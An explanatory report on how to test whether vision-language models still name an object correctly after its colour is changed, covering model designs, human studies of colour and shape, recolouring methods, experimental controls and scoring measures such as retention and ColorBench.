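# Do vision-language models keep an object's category when its colour changes?

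## What the question asks and how the models assign a category

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together. Some VLMs match pictures to captions, and others answer questions about a picture in words. Both kinds can name the object in a photograph, but it is harder to tell from a model's output alone what the name depends on. Colour is convenient to vary because an experimenter can change it without changing the object's shape or parts.

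A photograph of a strawberry can be edited to turn the fruit blue without changing the seeds, leaves or tapering outline. A model asked what the picture shows might answer "strawberry", or it might answer "blueberry", which matches little besides the colour. It might also answer "a blue fruit", which is true but doesn't show whether the model still classifies the object as a strawberry. Blue is a better test colour than white because some strawberries, such as the pineberry, are white. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026), which looks for colours that contradict common knowledge, rejects white for that reason and chooses blue.

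An object's category is the kind of thing it is, such as a strawberry. Colour is a surface attribute, a visible property that can change while the object's shape and parts stay the same. A category's canonical colour is the one its members usually have, such as red for strawberries or yellow for bananas. The question is whether a model that has learned a category still assigns it when an object loses its canonical colour but is otherwise unchanged. The answer depends partly on how the model gets from pixels to a name, and there are two main designs for this.

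### Matching a picture to captions

OpenAI's CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it between that image and the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

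Nothing in this training mentions categories. To get one out of CLIP, the tester writes a caption for each candidate, usually from the template "A photo of a {label}.", and computes the cosine similarity *c* between the image and each caption. CLIP multiplies these similarities by a learned scale *s*, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

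*p*(caption *i*) = exp(*s* · *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s* · *c*ⱼ)

The caption with the highest probability supplies the label. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that raw similarities between images and captions generally fall in a narrow range, from roughly zero to 0.4. The figures in the following example are invented, but they stay within that range and use a scale of 100.

| Caption | Red strawberry: similarity | Probability | Blue strawberry: similarity | Probability |
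|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a strawberry. | 0.30 | 99.3% | 0.27 | 24% |
| A photo of a blueberry. | 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.28 | 67% |
| A photo of a blue fruit. | 0.21 | under 0.1% | 0.26 | 9% |

The label changes from strawberry to blueberry, and the probability of "strawberry" falls by three quarters, but the similarity between the picture and the strawberry caption drops by only 0.03. The similarity to the blueberry caption rises by the same amount and ends slightly higher. If the tester deletes the blueberry caption and changes nothing else, "strawberry" wins the blue picture with 73%. So a changed label in CLIP means that a different caption now matches best among those the tester chose. The third caption, "a blue fruit", raises a different problem because it is true of the blue picture, yet the softmax makes it compete with "strawberry" as though only one could be true. If it won, the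 result would be hard to score as a category error and even harder to score as a success.

### Answering in words

Generative VLMs write an answer instead of choosing from a list of captions. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and simple example, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes its steps. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each patch. A small adapter network then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's text tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model processes the visual tokens followed by the question's tokens, and generates an answer one token at a time.

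Later systems generally keep this basic design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a vision encoder, followed by a small network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and then a language model. "Native" models, which *From Pixels to Words* (2026) reviews and extends, are an exception because they feed image patches straight into a single network with no separate vision encoder.

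A generative model can call the blue object "a strawberry", "a blue strawberry" or "a strawberry-shaped sweet", so its answer isn't biased by a fixed set of labels, but it can depend on how the question is worded. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models 469 recoloured pictures of everyday objects. For a blue strawberry, they asked what colour this strawberry is and what colour a strawberry usually is. The models answered the second question correctly only 18% to 56% of the time when shown the recoloured picture, compared with more than 90% when shown the ordinary one. They mostly reported the colour they had been shown.

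That result concerns what the models report about colour. Both questions contain the word "strawberry", so the experimenter has already assigned the category. A model can correctly answer "blue" without showing whether it would have called the object a strawberry on its own. A test of category has to leave the name out of the question ("What object is this?") or offer it as one option among several.

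### Robustness, new combinations and binding

When a model does say "strawberry", people draw at least three different conclusions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest conclusion is robustness, which means that the model gives the same label after the colour changes. A test item shows the same strawberry in two pictures, first red and then blue, with the same question about each. The model passes if it answers "strawberry" both times. It can do this without using colour at all, so a model given black-and-white copies of the pictures might do very well, since the copies would remove most of the difference between them.

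Compositional generalisation is a stronger requirement, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) define in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* as the ability to combine known concepts in a novel way. For example, someone who has seen a wood chair and a green apple can imagine a green chair. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) finds no agreed definition of the related term "combinatorial generalization", which some authors treat as a synonym, and it separates new combinations of features from new combinations of objects. Recolouring involves only new combinations of features, since the model must handle a colour and a category together after seeing each only in other combinations.

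In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) rendered cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in eight colours and withheld some colour–shape combinations from training. For instance, a model might see the colour red and the category cube in training, through red spheres and grey cubes, but never a red cube. At test time the model sees a single red cube and picks from all 32 colour–shape labels.

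The colour-blind model that passed the strawberry test would fail this one. ViLT, one of the models that Pearson and colleagues trained, labelled cyan cones as blue cones, which is a colour error, and grey cylinders as grey cubes, which is a category error. Only the category error is the failure at issue here, but plain accuracy counts each as one mistake, so a published figure for withheld combinations does not directly measure how often a model keeps the category.

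Then there is attribute binding, which arises only when a picture holds several objects. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe binding as telling which features belong to which objects. A list of the features present (red, blue, square, circle) does not settle whether the square is the red one. For a test item, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, use a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle with two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped. On a set of simple rendered shapes CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time, and on two other synthetic sets 51% and 50%, where a coin would get 50%. (The information is not missing from CLIP's vectors: a simple classifier trained on the image vectors alone recovers it.)

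*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that CLIP named the colour of a single unnaturally coloured object about 80% of the time, but when a picture contained two such objects, it chose between their colours almost at random. If a picture showed a blue strawberry beside a yellow cup, a model could detect both objects and both colours without connecting the blue to the strawberry. It would still have both categories right, so this binding error is little evidence of whether recolouring changed the category the model assigned to the strawberry. It therefore makes sense to start testing category with one object per picture.

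Another weakness of caption tests like this is that the correct answer can sometimes be guessed from the text alone. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-2, a language model that receives no image, on a benchmark where the wrong caption swaps two attributes, as in "the black floor and the wood bag". GPT-2 picked the true caption 77% of the time, compared with 61% for CLIP. Captions about orange squares and blue triangles avoid this problem because they are equally plausible with the colours swapped. But "a red strawberry and a blue cup" is more plausible than "a blue strawberry and a red cup", so the text favours the first caption regardless of the picture.

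In practice, these abilities can only partly be treated as one. *Exploring the Spectrum of Visio-Linguistic Compositionality and Recognition* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) compared 274 versions of CLIP-style models on object recognition and on a broad set of compositional tests, including attribute swaps. Across models with ordinary pretraining, the two scores rose together. But models given extra training to improve their compositional scores became less accurate at recognising objects. So a high score on new combinations is not a reliable sign that a model names objects well, at least if it was trained to raise that score.

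### What "learned" can mean

"Learned" is also ambiguous, because a model may have learned a category from general pretraining, from a training set that a researcher controls, or from a few examples in the prompt.

Vision-language models learn the category "strawberry" during pretraining. To build CLIP's training data, Radford and colleagues searched for image–text pairs with half a million queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the whole model on about a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data in one stage alone. They also replaced sparse captions with generated ones that name the main object and describe how it looks, so captions that mention a strawberry may well give its usual colour too. Outsiders cannot tell how many blue strawberries the data also included, as sweets, cartoons or dyed novelties. For a category learned this way, the natural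 test is to recolour the familiar object and see whether the model still names it correctly. A pass is evidence of robustness, but it cannot show that the combination of object and colour was new to the model.

To show that, the researcher has to decide what goes into training. Adding more data is not enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) argues that attributes and objects combine in so many ways that most combinations stay rare however large the dataset grows. That study instead trains models from scratch on designed datasets. Pearson and colleagues started from models with ordinary pretraining and trained them further on 20 to 40 pictures per colour–shape pair. A withheld pairing, such as the red cube, is therefore absent only from the additional training. Before that training began, CLIP already labelled 87% of the single-object test pictures with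 withheld pairings correctly, which suggests that such pairings were hardly new to it. Withholding a combination is the right test for a category learned in a controlled set, but how much a pass proves depends on what the model had seen earlier.

Learning from the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. The tester shows a generative VLM a picture of an unfamiliar green object, writes that this is a "dax", and then asks about further pictures. "Dax" is a nonce word, invented so that the model cannot already know it. The correct answer is less certain here than it was for the strawberry. Radford and colleagues point out that many hypotheses fit when a learner has only examples to go on, especially a single example, and that one picture contains many visual concepts. "Dax" could name the shape, the green, or green things of that shape. Showing only a recoloured dax is not enough to tell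 which meaning the model has learned, because a model that calls everything a dax would pass. The test also needs a different object in the original green, to check whether the model has taken "dax" to mean the colour.

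## Choosing the objects and recolouring them

Before recolouring each object, the tester has to decide what the right answer will be, which depends on how colour relates to the object's category. A cup is still a cup in any colour, so a model that stops calling it a cup when it is blue has made a mistake. The right answer is less obvious for a lime recoloured yellow, because it looks much like a lemon.

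Colour is irrelevant to whether an object is a cup, a chair or a hammer. Strawberries are typically red, but colour doesn't define them, so a blue one with the usual shape, seeds and leaves is presumably a dyed strawberry. For a few categories, colour is part or all of the definition. A red signal light edited to green is a green light, and a model that still called it a red light would be wrong. Colour is also part of the definition of some bird species, because related species can have nearly the same shape and birdwatchers tell them apart partly by plumage.

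Whether a recoloured object keeps its category also depends on the name used for it. A red traffic light edited to another colour is no longer a red light, but it is still a traffic light. A cardinal turned blue is still a bird, though people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still a cardinal. A test that asks for everyday names like "bird" will have fewer of these disputes than one that asks for species.

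A ripe tomato edited to green is still a tomato, but real tomatoes are also green for weeks before they ripen. A model could answer correctly because its training data included plenty of green tomatoes, and that would reveal little about how it handles colours tomatoes never have. Green bananas raise the same problem. Recolouring both fruits blue avoids it, and a tester who also wants to use green should report those items separately.

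### What people do when an object's appearance changes

These groups should rest on more than the tester's intuition, and psychologists have studied how people treat similar cases. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones ran an experiment with the word "dax". As Smith and Pereira describe it, two- and three-year-olds saw an unfamiliar wooden object and heard "This is a dax." An experimenter then showed them objects that matched it in shape, size or texture and asked whether each one was a dax. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the original was a blue, U-shaped toy about two inches square. The seven test toys included larger and smaller ones of the same shape, some made of cloth or sponge, and some with the same size and texture but a different shape.

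The children extended the word to toys of the same shape. Adults did too, regardless of texture or size, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

None of these accounts lists colour among the properties that the experimenters varied, so the result only indirectly supports ignoring colour. An MIT thesis, *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, provides more direct evidence. Two-year-olds learned a word for an unfamiliar object and then chose between two other things. They picked the one with the same shape and size, even though it differed in both substance and colour. When the word named a non-solid substance, they instead chose the same substance in a different shape.

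Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) summarise the experiments by Landau's group as showing that, by the age of three, children extend a count noun by shape but an adjective by colour or texture. A tester who wants to teach a category should therefore use the noun ("this is a dax") rather than the adjective ("this is a dax one").

Food may be an exception to the shape bias, which matters here because many objects with a typical colour are foods. Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be*, cite evidence that three- to four-year-olds rely more on colour than on shape when they decide whether a new item is food. The children were judging whether an item was food, not which food it was, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that results from a wooden toy apply to fruit.

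Frank Keil's experiments, published in 1989, changed far more than colour. *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) reports that children aged five to ten saw a picture of an object, heard how doctors had altered it, saw a picture of the result and said what it now was. JoVE's *categories and inductive inferences* retells a story in which doctors turn a raccoon black with a white stripe and implant glands that make it smell like a skunk. In another story, from a companion JoVE page, they remove the handle and spout from a coffeepot, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food.

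Keil scored an answer 1 if the child thought the object had become something else, 2 if the child was unsure, and 3 if the child thought it was still the same kind of thing. Asplin estimated from Keil's graphs that the average score for living things rose from 1.75 in kindergarten to 2.8 in fourth grade, while the average for artefacts stayed between 1.2 and 1.4. Kelemen and Carey (2007) report that adults also refused to call an animal a skunk if its skunk-like features came from surgery or an injected chemical.

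The artefact scores are not evidence that a recoloured cup stops being a cup. The coffeepot became a bird feeder because the doctors gave it a new function, whereas a cup recoloured blue can still hold tea. The raccoon story doesn't isolate colour either. Keil's closest case to a pure colour change was a grapefruit that the doctors injected with sugar and dyed orange, which changed its taste as well as its colour.

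Keil's high scores for living things may also depend on how he ran the interviews. Asplin repeated the experiment with a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know the hypotheses. Her ten-year-olds averaged only 1.35 on familiar natural objects, and adults averaged 1.6 on their first answer. When the interviewer asked what kind of offspring the altered thing would have, adults averaged 2.27. Asplin suggests that Keil's interviewers, by repeatedly challenging the children's answers, either made the children think harder or led them towards the expected answer.

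A more basic difference between Keil's task and a test of a VLM is that his participants knew the object's history, while the model is given only the final picture. Someone who saw the altered raccoon without hearing the story would probably say "skunk", and it would be unfair to mark that wrong. So "strawberry" is the right answer for an edited picture of a strawberry only if people who haven't seen the original can still recognise it as one.

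### Measuring how typical a colour is

Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, measured how strongly people associate objects with a colour. They gave 30 students the names of 48 objects and ten seconds per name to list three perceptual features. The students then wrote down each object's typical colour. The researchers ranked the objects by how many students had listed a colour first, and classed the top twelve as high in colour diagnosticity if at least 80% of the students also agreed on the typical colour.

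| Object | Typical colour | Students who agreed on it | Students who listed a colour first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Yellow | 100% | 90% |
| Strawberry | Red | 100% | 77% |
| Tomato | Red | 97% | 77% |
| Apple | Red | 97% | 53% |
| Pear | Yellow | 53% | 33% |
| Lamp | White | 53% | 7% |
| Table | Brown | 100% | 0% |

Strawberries and tomatoes just missed the top twelve. The last row shows why one question is not enough. Every student said that tables are typically brown, but none listed brown first as a feature of a table. Tanaka and Presnell attribute this to people listing features that distinguish an object from similar ones. Yellow helps to tell a banana from other fruit, but brown doesn't help to tell a table from a chair.

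They then tested whether these ratings predict recognition. In the experiment closest to a recolouring test, 30 other students read a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Each picture was in the usual colour, in greyscale or in a wrong colour, such as a blue banana. For colour-diagnostic objects, correct responses took 612 milliseconds in the usual colour, 667 in greyscale and 718 in the wrong colour. Compared with greyscale, the usual colour sped up responses by about as much as the wrong colour slowed them. For objects without a strong colour association, the times were 630, 635 and 662 milliseconds, and the differences were not reliable.

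The error rates are just as relevant here. Across all the objects, people made errors on 2% of pictures in the usual colour and 5% in the wrong colour. A wrong colour slowed them down but rarely stopped them from accepting the name. This is good evidence that colour can be typical of a category without defining it. (The name came first in this experiment, though, which makes the task easier than naming an object from scratch.)

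In an earlier experiment, people chose between two names, so someone deciding between "banana" and "cucumber" could have answered as soon as they saw yellow. Tanaka and Presnell therefore had another group name the pictures aloud without options. Colour still made naming faster and more accurate for the colour-diagnostic objects, so that shortcut can't fully explain the effect of colour.

The effect is less clear for individual objects. Only carrots, corn and lemons drew consistently faster responses in colour than in greyscale across the tasks. Eight of the twelve colour-diagnostic objects were natural, while nine of the twelve comparison objects were human-made, so it is hard to separate the effect of a typical colour from the effect of being a plant. *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision* (Wurm, Legge and colleagues, 1993) tested only foods and found that colour sped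 up naming, but not in proportion to how diagnostic the colour was.

*The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, gives more support to the distinction. It reports that colour had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations for colour-diagnostic objects and a marginal 0.18 for others. Colour diagnosticity changed the size of the effect more than any other factor in the analysis.

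### Why the test needs its own ratings

Lists of colour-diagnostic objects depend heavily on how people made them, which is a reason not to copy Tanaka and Presnell's list, even though copying it would save time. In 1988, Biederman and Ju had three judges decide which objects were colour-diagnostic. Of the seven objects they counted as high, only the banana was also high in Tanaka and Presnell's study, where fish, nails and forks were low. Tanaka and Presnell attribute the difference to the earlier study's reliance on typical colour alone. In their own data, typical-colour judgements and feature lists correlated at only 0.54.

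The 1999 ratings also came from students at one American college, who unanimously called taxis yellow, though Londoners might well say black. The students rated names rather than the particular pictures that a VLM test uses. A name like "pepper" covers red, green and yellow peppers, but the photograph shows only one of them.

A bigger gap is that neither rating measures whether people consider a blue lemon a lemon. The ratings can distinguish lemons from tables, but not categories where colour is typical from categories where it is defining. To make that distinction, raters need to be asked whether the recoloured object still belongs to its category. In a study of objects that were cut, crushed or melted, Girgis and colleagues asked, "Is this an apple or not an apple?" Answers differed between foods and non-foods, which is another reason to collect judgements for each category rather than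 generalise from one domain to another.

A workable procedure uses two groups of people. One group sees only the objects' names, lists their features and gives their typical colours. The other sees only recoloured pictures, names each object freely and then answers the membership question. If nearly everyone accepts the recoloured object as a member, colour is irrelevant to the category when few people in the first group listed a colour, and typical of it when many did. If most people reject the object, they are treating colour as at least partly defining, unless the edit has damaged the picture. The main score should exclude categories on which people split. Any cut-off, such as 90% acceptance, is somewhat arbitrary, so the tester should fix it before running any model.

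The raters' answers also depend on which pictures the tester chooses. *The Influence of Color Information* (Bramao, 2011) lists conditions in which researchers have proposed that colour helps recognition, including when an object's shape is degraded or not distinctive. Raters would therefore rely more on colour to identify a blurry orange or a distant lemon. Sharp photographs that show leaves, seeds or handles give raters a fair chance of recognising the object after its colour changes.

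### Rotating the hue

The easiest way to recolour a picture is to rotate its hue. Image files usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue (RGB). Software can convert these to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest RGB numbers, divided by the largest. Value is the largest RGB number. Hue rotation adds the same angle to every pixel's hue and leaves saturation and value unchanged.

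For a rotation of 180° there is a shortcut. Each RGB value *c* becomes

*c*′ = max + min − *c*

where max and min are the largest and smallest of that pixel's three values. Take a strawberry pixel at (200, 40, 40). The maximum and minimum add up to 240, so the new pixel is (40, 200, 200), which is cyan.

The saturation and value are the same as before, but the pixel is much brighter. A standard measure of brightness is luma, a weighted sum of the three values. The Rec. 601 television standard gives most weight to green, because people's eyes are most sensitive to it:

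luma = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

The red pixel has a luma of about 88 and the cyan one about 152. Other rotations of the same pixel change the brightness by different amounts, and some of them darken it:

| Hue | RGB | Luma |
|---|---|---|
| Red (original) | (200, 40, 40) | 88 |
| Yellow | (200, 200, 40) | 182 |
| Green | (40, 200, 40) | 134 |
| Cyan | (40, 200, 200) | 152 |
| Blue | (40, 40, 200) | 58 |
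| Magenta | (200, 40, 200) | 106 |

If a model did worse on yellow strawberries than on magenta ones, the difference in brightness could be responsible. The rotation can also reverse the light and dark parts of an object. A pale seed at (210, 180, 90) has a luma of about 179, which makes it lighter than the red flesh around it. A 180° rotation changes it to (90, 120, 210), with a luma of about 121, which makes it darker than the flesh, now cyan. The outline stays the same, but a model that relied on seeing light seeds on darker flesh could fail to recognise the strawberry for a reason that has little to do with hue.

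The tester can instead hold luma constant by replacing each value *c* with 2 × luma − *c*, which reverses the colour but keeps the brightness. For the strawberry pixel this gives roughly (−24, 136, 136), which no screen can show because the red value is negative. The tester has to weaken the colour until it fits, at about (0, 125, 125), a dark teal with a luma of 88. The seeds then stay lighter than the flesh, but the new colour is duller than the original red. Luma only approximates how bright a colour looks. Colour spaces designed around human perception, such as CIELAB, approximate it better, but they can also produce colours that no screen can show.

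Hue rotation does not change grey, black and white pixels. Their red, green and blue values are equal, so max + min − *c* gives back *c*. A white cup stays white at any angle, and counting it as a recoloured object would credit the model for handling a change that never happened. The white highlights on a strawberry also stay white, which is realistic because glossy objects of any colour have whitish highlights under white light.

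The rest of the picture also changes. A leaf at (60, 140, 50) becomes (130, 50, 140), which is purple, and skin, grass and wooden tables change colour too. If the model then fails, the tester can't tell whether the fruit's colour or the strangeness of the whole scene caused the failure.

### Changing only the object

A segmentation mask, made by hand or by a segmentation model, marks which pixels belong to the strawberry. The software rotates the hue of only those pixels, so the background doesn't change. A careful mask can also leave out the leaves.

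The errors are now mostly at the edges, where some pixels mix the fruit with the white plate. A mask that is slightly too small leaves a thin pink outline around a cyan strawberry, and one that is too large recolours part of the plate. The plate may also still show a faint red reflection. A model might use the outline or the reflection as a trace of the original colour.

White and grey objects need a tint instead of a hue rotation. One method multiplies every pixel by the target colour. Multiplying a white cup's pixel at (230, 230, 230) by (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) gives (46, 69, 207), a strong blue. The shading survives because the multiplication scales light and dark parts of the cup by the same factors. But the luma drops from 230 to about 78. Some drop is unavoidable because a strong blue is always much darker than white. Highlights also turn blue unless the tester restores them.

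In generative editing, the tester gives an image model the photograph and an instruction such as "make the strawberry blue", and the model paints a new version. This can fix what a mask gets wrong, including the reflection on the plate, and it works on white objects. But the model may change more than the colour. It may smooth away the seeds, alter the outline or shift the lighting. It may also make the strawberry look more like something that is naturally blue. A strawberry that has become rounder and lost its seeds is a poor test of whether colour alone changes the label.

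A tester can catch some unintended changes by comparing the two pictures. Outside the object they should be almost identical, and inside it the outlines and seeds should line up. Pasting the edited fruit back into the original photograph removes changes to the background but brings back the edge problems of a mask. If the editor succeeds only with some objects, discarding the failures changes which categories are in the test, so the tester should report how many were discarded from each category.

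### Photographing real objects in every colour

The remaining option is to make or buy the same object in several colours and photograph each one. Five shapes in four colours require twenty objects. The light, shadows and reflections are real, and there are no editing marks for a model to pick up.

Having every combination also lets the tester show each shape equally often in each colour, so that colour alone gives no clue to the category. A model that relied only on colour would guess the shape correctly about one time in five. This balance matters most when the tester is also teaching the category, because any combination left out is then a deliberate choice. The rendered cubes and cones that Pearson and colleagues used have the same advantage and allow exact control over lighting and position, but they look much less like everyday photographs.

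Real objects vary in ways that software edits don't. Paint can change an object's gloss or hide wood grain, and two cups from the same factory may differ slightly in shape. Many cameras also adjust exposure and colour balance automatically, so the background can look warmer and brighter behind a large blue object than behind a red one. Using fixed camera settings, fixed lamps and a marked position on the table removes most of this variation. The choice of objects is a bigger limitation. Toys and cups are easy to get in four colours, but strawberries aren't naturally blue, and a painted one may look like plastic.

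For familiar categories, a masked edit with luma held roughly constant is probably the best default, because it changes the least. Real objects are better for new categories, since the tester can design them from the start. Generative edits are most useful where a masked edit leaves obvious traces.

### Controls

Whichever method the tester uses, a model can fail to name a recoloured object for reasons other than the new colour. A greyscale version of the original helps separate the effect of losing the usual colour from the effect of adding a wrong one. If a model names the red strawberry but fails on both the greyscale and the blue one, it may rely on red. If it fails only on the blue one, the blue itself impairs recognition. Tanaka and Presnell's three versions of each picture allowed the same comparison with people.

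Converting the blue version to greyscale is also a quick way to check the edit. If the model can name the object in the greyscale original but not in the greyscale copy of the edit, the edit must have damaged something other than hue, such as the contrast between seeds and flesh, because neither picture contains any hue. When an edit holds luma constant, the two greyscale pictures should be nearly identical.

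Brightness needs checking in human studies too. Tanaka and Presnell used a photometer and found that their colour and greyscale pictures were closely matched, with colour-diagnostic objects measuring 12.94 and 12.52 candelas per square metre respectively. They give no figures for the wrong-colour versions, so differences in brightness may account for some of the slowing they found.

Another control uses the same editing method but ends with a plausible colour, such as turning a red pepper yellow or a red apple green. If the model no longer gives the right label, marks left by the editing are a likely cause. Strawberries have fewer plausible colours, but a hue shift of 10° turns an RGB value of (200, 40, 40) into about (200, 67, 40), which is still a believable red. This edit is much smaller than a change to blue, so it could miss damage that only a large change would cause. A tester using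 a generative editor can instead ask it to repaint the strawberry in its original red, which involves a similar amount of repainting to turning it blue.

Recolouring the background while the fruit stays red tests whether any unusual colour lowers the model's accuracy. The change should be as odd as the one to the fruit, such as blue leaves or a blue hand holding it, because a red strawberry on a blue plate is ordinary. If accuracy drops as much as it did for the blue strawberry, the drop is little evidence of how the model treats the colour of strawberries.

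Finally, people have to confirm that the recoloured object is still recognisable. If the raters who named the edited pictures saw the final versions, their answers already provide much of this confirmation. Raters should not see a list of possible names first, and each should see only one version of each object, because someone who has just seen a red strawberry will easily recognise a blue one. Tanaka and Presnell's participants read the names of all 24 objects before the naming task and saw the same objects in both colour and greyscale. That suits a study of reaction times, but it makes recognition easier than it is for a model that sees a picture without preparation.

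If people can't name an edited picture, the tester should remove it so that it doesn't count against the model. The tester should also record how many pictures were removed from each category, because removing difficult pictures makes the test easier. When colour defines the category, as with signal lights, people should give the edited picture a new name, and a model that keeps the old name has failed.

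## Scoring whether the category was kept

The most obvious score, accuracy on the recoloured pictures, does not distinguish objects that the model stopped recognising after the colour change from objects that it never recognised. Other measures avoid this problem but have other limitations, which are easiest to see when all the measures are applied to the same data.

Suppose a tester has 100 objects that are not normally blue. The tester photographs each one in its usual colour and edits a copy to make the object blue. Each object also has a foil, which is an object from another category in the first object's usual colour. For the strawberry, the foil is a red tomato. The model sees one picture at a time and has to say whether it shows a strawberry (or a carrot, and so on). These are its invented answers for the 100 objects:

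| | Accepted when blue | Rejected when blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in usual colour | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Rejected in usual colour | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The model also wrongly accepts 12 of the 100 foils. The tester then adds purple and turquoise versions of each object, and the model accepts 62 objects in all four colours. Finally, the tester shows each blue object beside its foil and asks which is the strawberry. The model picks the blue object 84 times, the foil 11 times and neither 5 times.

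| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy drop | 90% − 78% | 12 points |
| Retention rate | 75 ÷ 90 | 83% |
| False acceptance rate | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Correct on every colour variant | 62 ÷ 100 | 62% |
| Shape choices minus colour choices | 84% − 11% | 73 points |

### What each measure leaves out

Readers can often calculate the raw accuracy drop from published figures, because it needs only two totals. But it doesn't show how many answers changed. The 12-point drop here comes from 15 objects that the model got right only before the colour change and 3 that it got right only afterwards. If those counts were 22 and 10, the drop would be the same, but nearly twice as many answers would have changed.

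A paired test looks only at the objects whose answers changed. The standard version, McNemar's test, starts by assuming that recolouring is as likely to make the model gain an object as lose one. The 18 changes would then behave like 18 coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would happen about 0.8% of the time. That is strong evidence that the blue versions are harder. With 22 lost and 10 gained, the probability is about 5%, so the same 12-point drop is much weaker evidence. The calculation treats every object as separate evidence. A set of 100 strawberry photographs would not meet this condition, because a model that has trouble with one blue strawberry will probably have trouble with most of them.

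The retention rate is the share of objects named correctly in their original colour that the model still names correctly after recolouring. It fits this report's question better because it excludes the ten objects that the model got wrong from the start. A rate below 100% doesn't always mean that the new colour caused the losses, because some of the 90 correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model can answer differently when it gets the same question twice. The control pictures, in which an editor repaints the objects in their original colours, give a baseline for these other losses. If the model keeps 97% of its correct answers on the control pictures, about 14 points of the loss are due to the change to blue.

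Retention also has a more serious weakness, which is that a model can score 100% by saying yes to everything. The false acceptance rate, the share of objects from other categories to which the model wrongly extends the label, exposes this. Compare two models that both accept all 100 objects in their usual colours, and then see 100 blue objects and 100 foils:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
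| Retention rate | 95% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 60% | 5% |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 135 | 185 |
| Share of its "yes" answers that are correct | 61% | 95% |

Model A scores five points higher than Model B on retention. But it also calls most of the foils strawberries, so its "yes" to a blue strawberry is weak evidence that it recognised one. Model B misses a few more blue strawberries but is much better at telling strawberries from other things.

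A false acceptance rate depends heavily on the foils. Almost any model can tell that a hammer isn't a strawberry, so a low rate on hammers means little. A red tomato is a harder foil, and showing it in blue as well makes the test more informative. If the model accepts 30% of red foils but only 5% of the same foils in blue, the red colour must be contributing to the false acceptances.

Showing the blue strawberry and the red tomato together makes the model choose between colour and everything else. The result is usually reported as shape choices minus colour choices, though a strawberry also differs from a tomato in its seeds and leaves. A score of 100 points means the model always followed shape, −100 means it always followed colour, and 0 means it had no overall preference. The score measures relative preference, so a model may reject the blue strawberry when shown it alone but still prefer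 it to a tomato. This is how the invented model could pick 84 blue objects here after accepting only 78 of them individually. A tester should also publish the two percentages, because 73 points could equally mean 73% shape choices, no colour choices and 27% refusals.

### ColorBench and the all-correct rule

The remaining measure gives credit for an object only if the model is right about every version of it. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 32 VLMs. It has 11 tasks about colour. The relevant one, on colour robustness, tests whether a model's answers stay correct when the colours in a picture change.

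The test's photographs come from CV-Bench, an older benchmark, and each has a multiple-choice question. Software divided each photograph into labelled segments and rotated the hue of one region by 90°, 180° or 270°. The region was the whole image, the object the question is about, or the largest segment unrelated to the question, so each photograph had nine edited versions. People then removed edits that looked unnatural or barely changed anything, leaving 493 original photographs. A photograph scores 1 if the model answers correctly for the original and all nine edits, and 0 otherwise. The model's final score is the average over the 493 photographs.

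| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 69.9% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% | – |

These models are all old now, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Larger models generally did better. The Spearman rank correlation between score and total model size was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. There were exceptions, such as the 76-billion-parameter version of InternVL2, which scored ten points below the 40-billion version. The correlation was stronger for the size of the language model (0.71) than for the size of the vision encoder (0.56). But Liang and colleagues point out that most model families use only one type of encoder, and that most encoders are about the same size, so this comparison doesn't show which part matters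 more.

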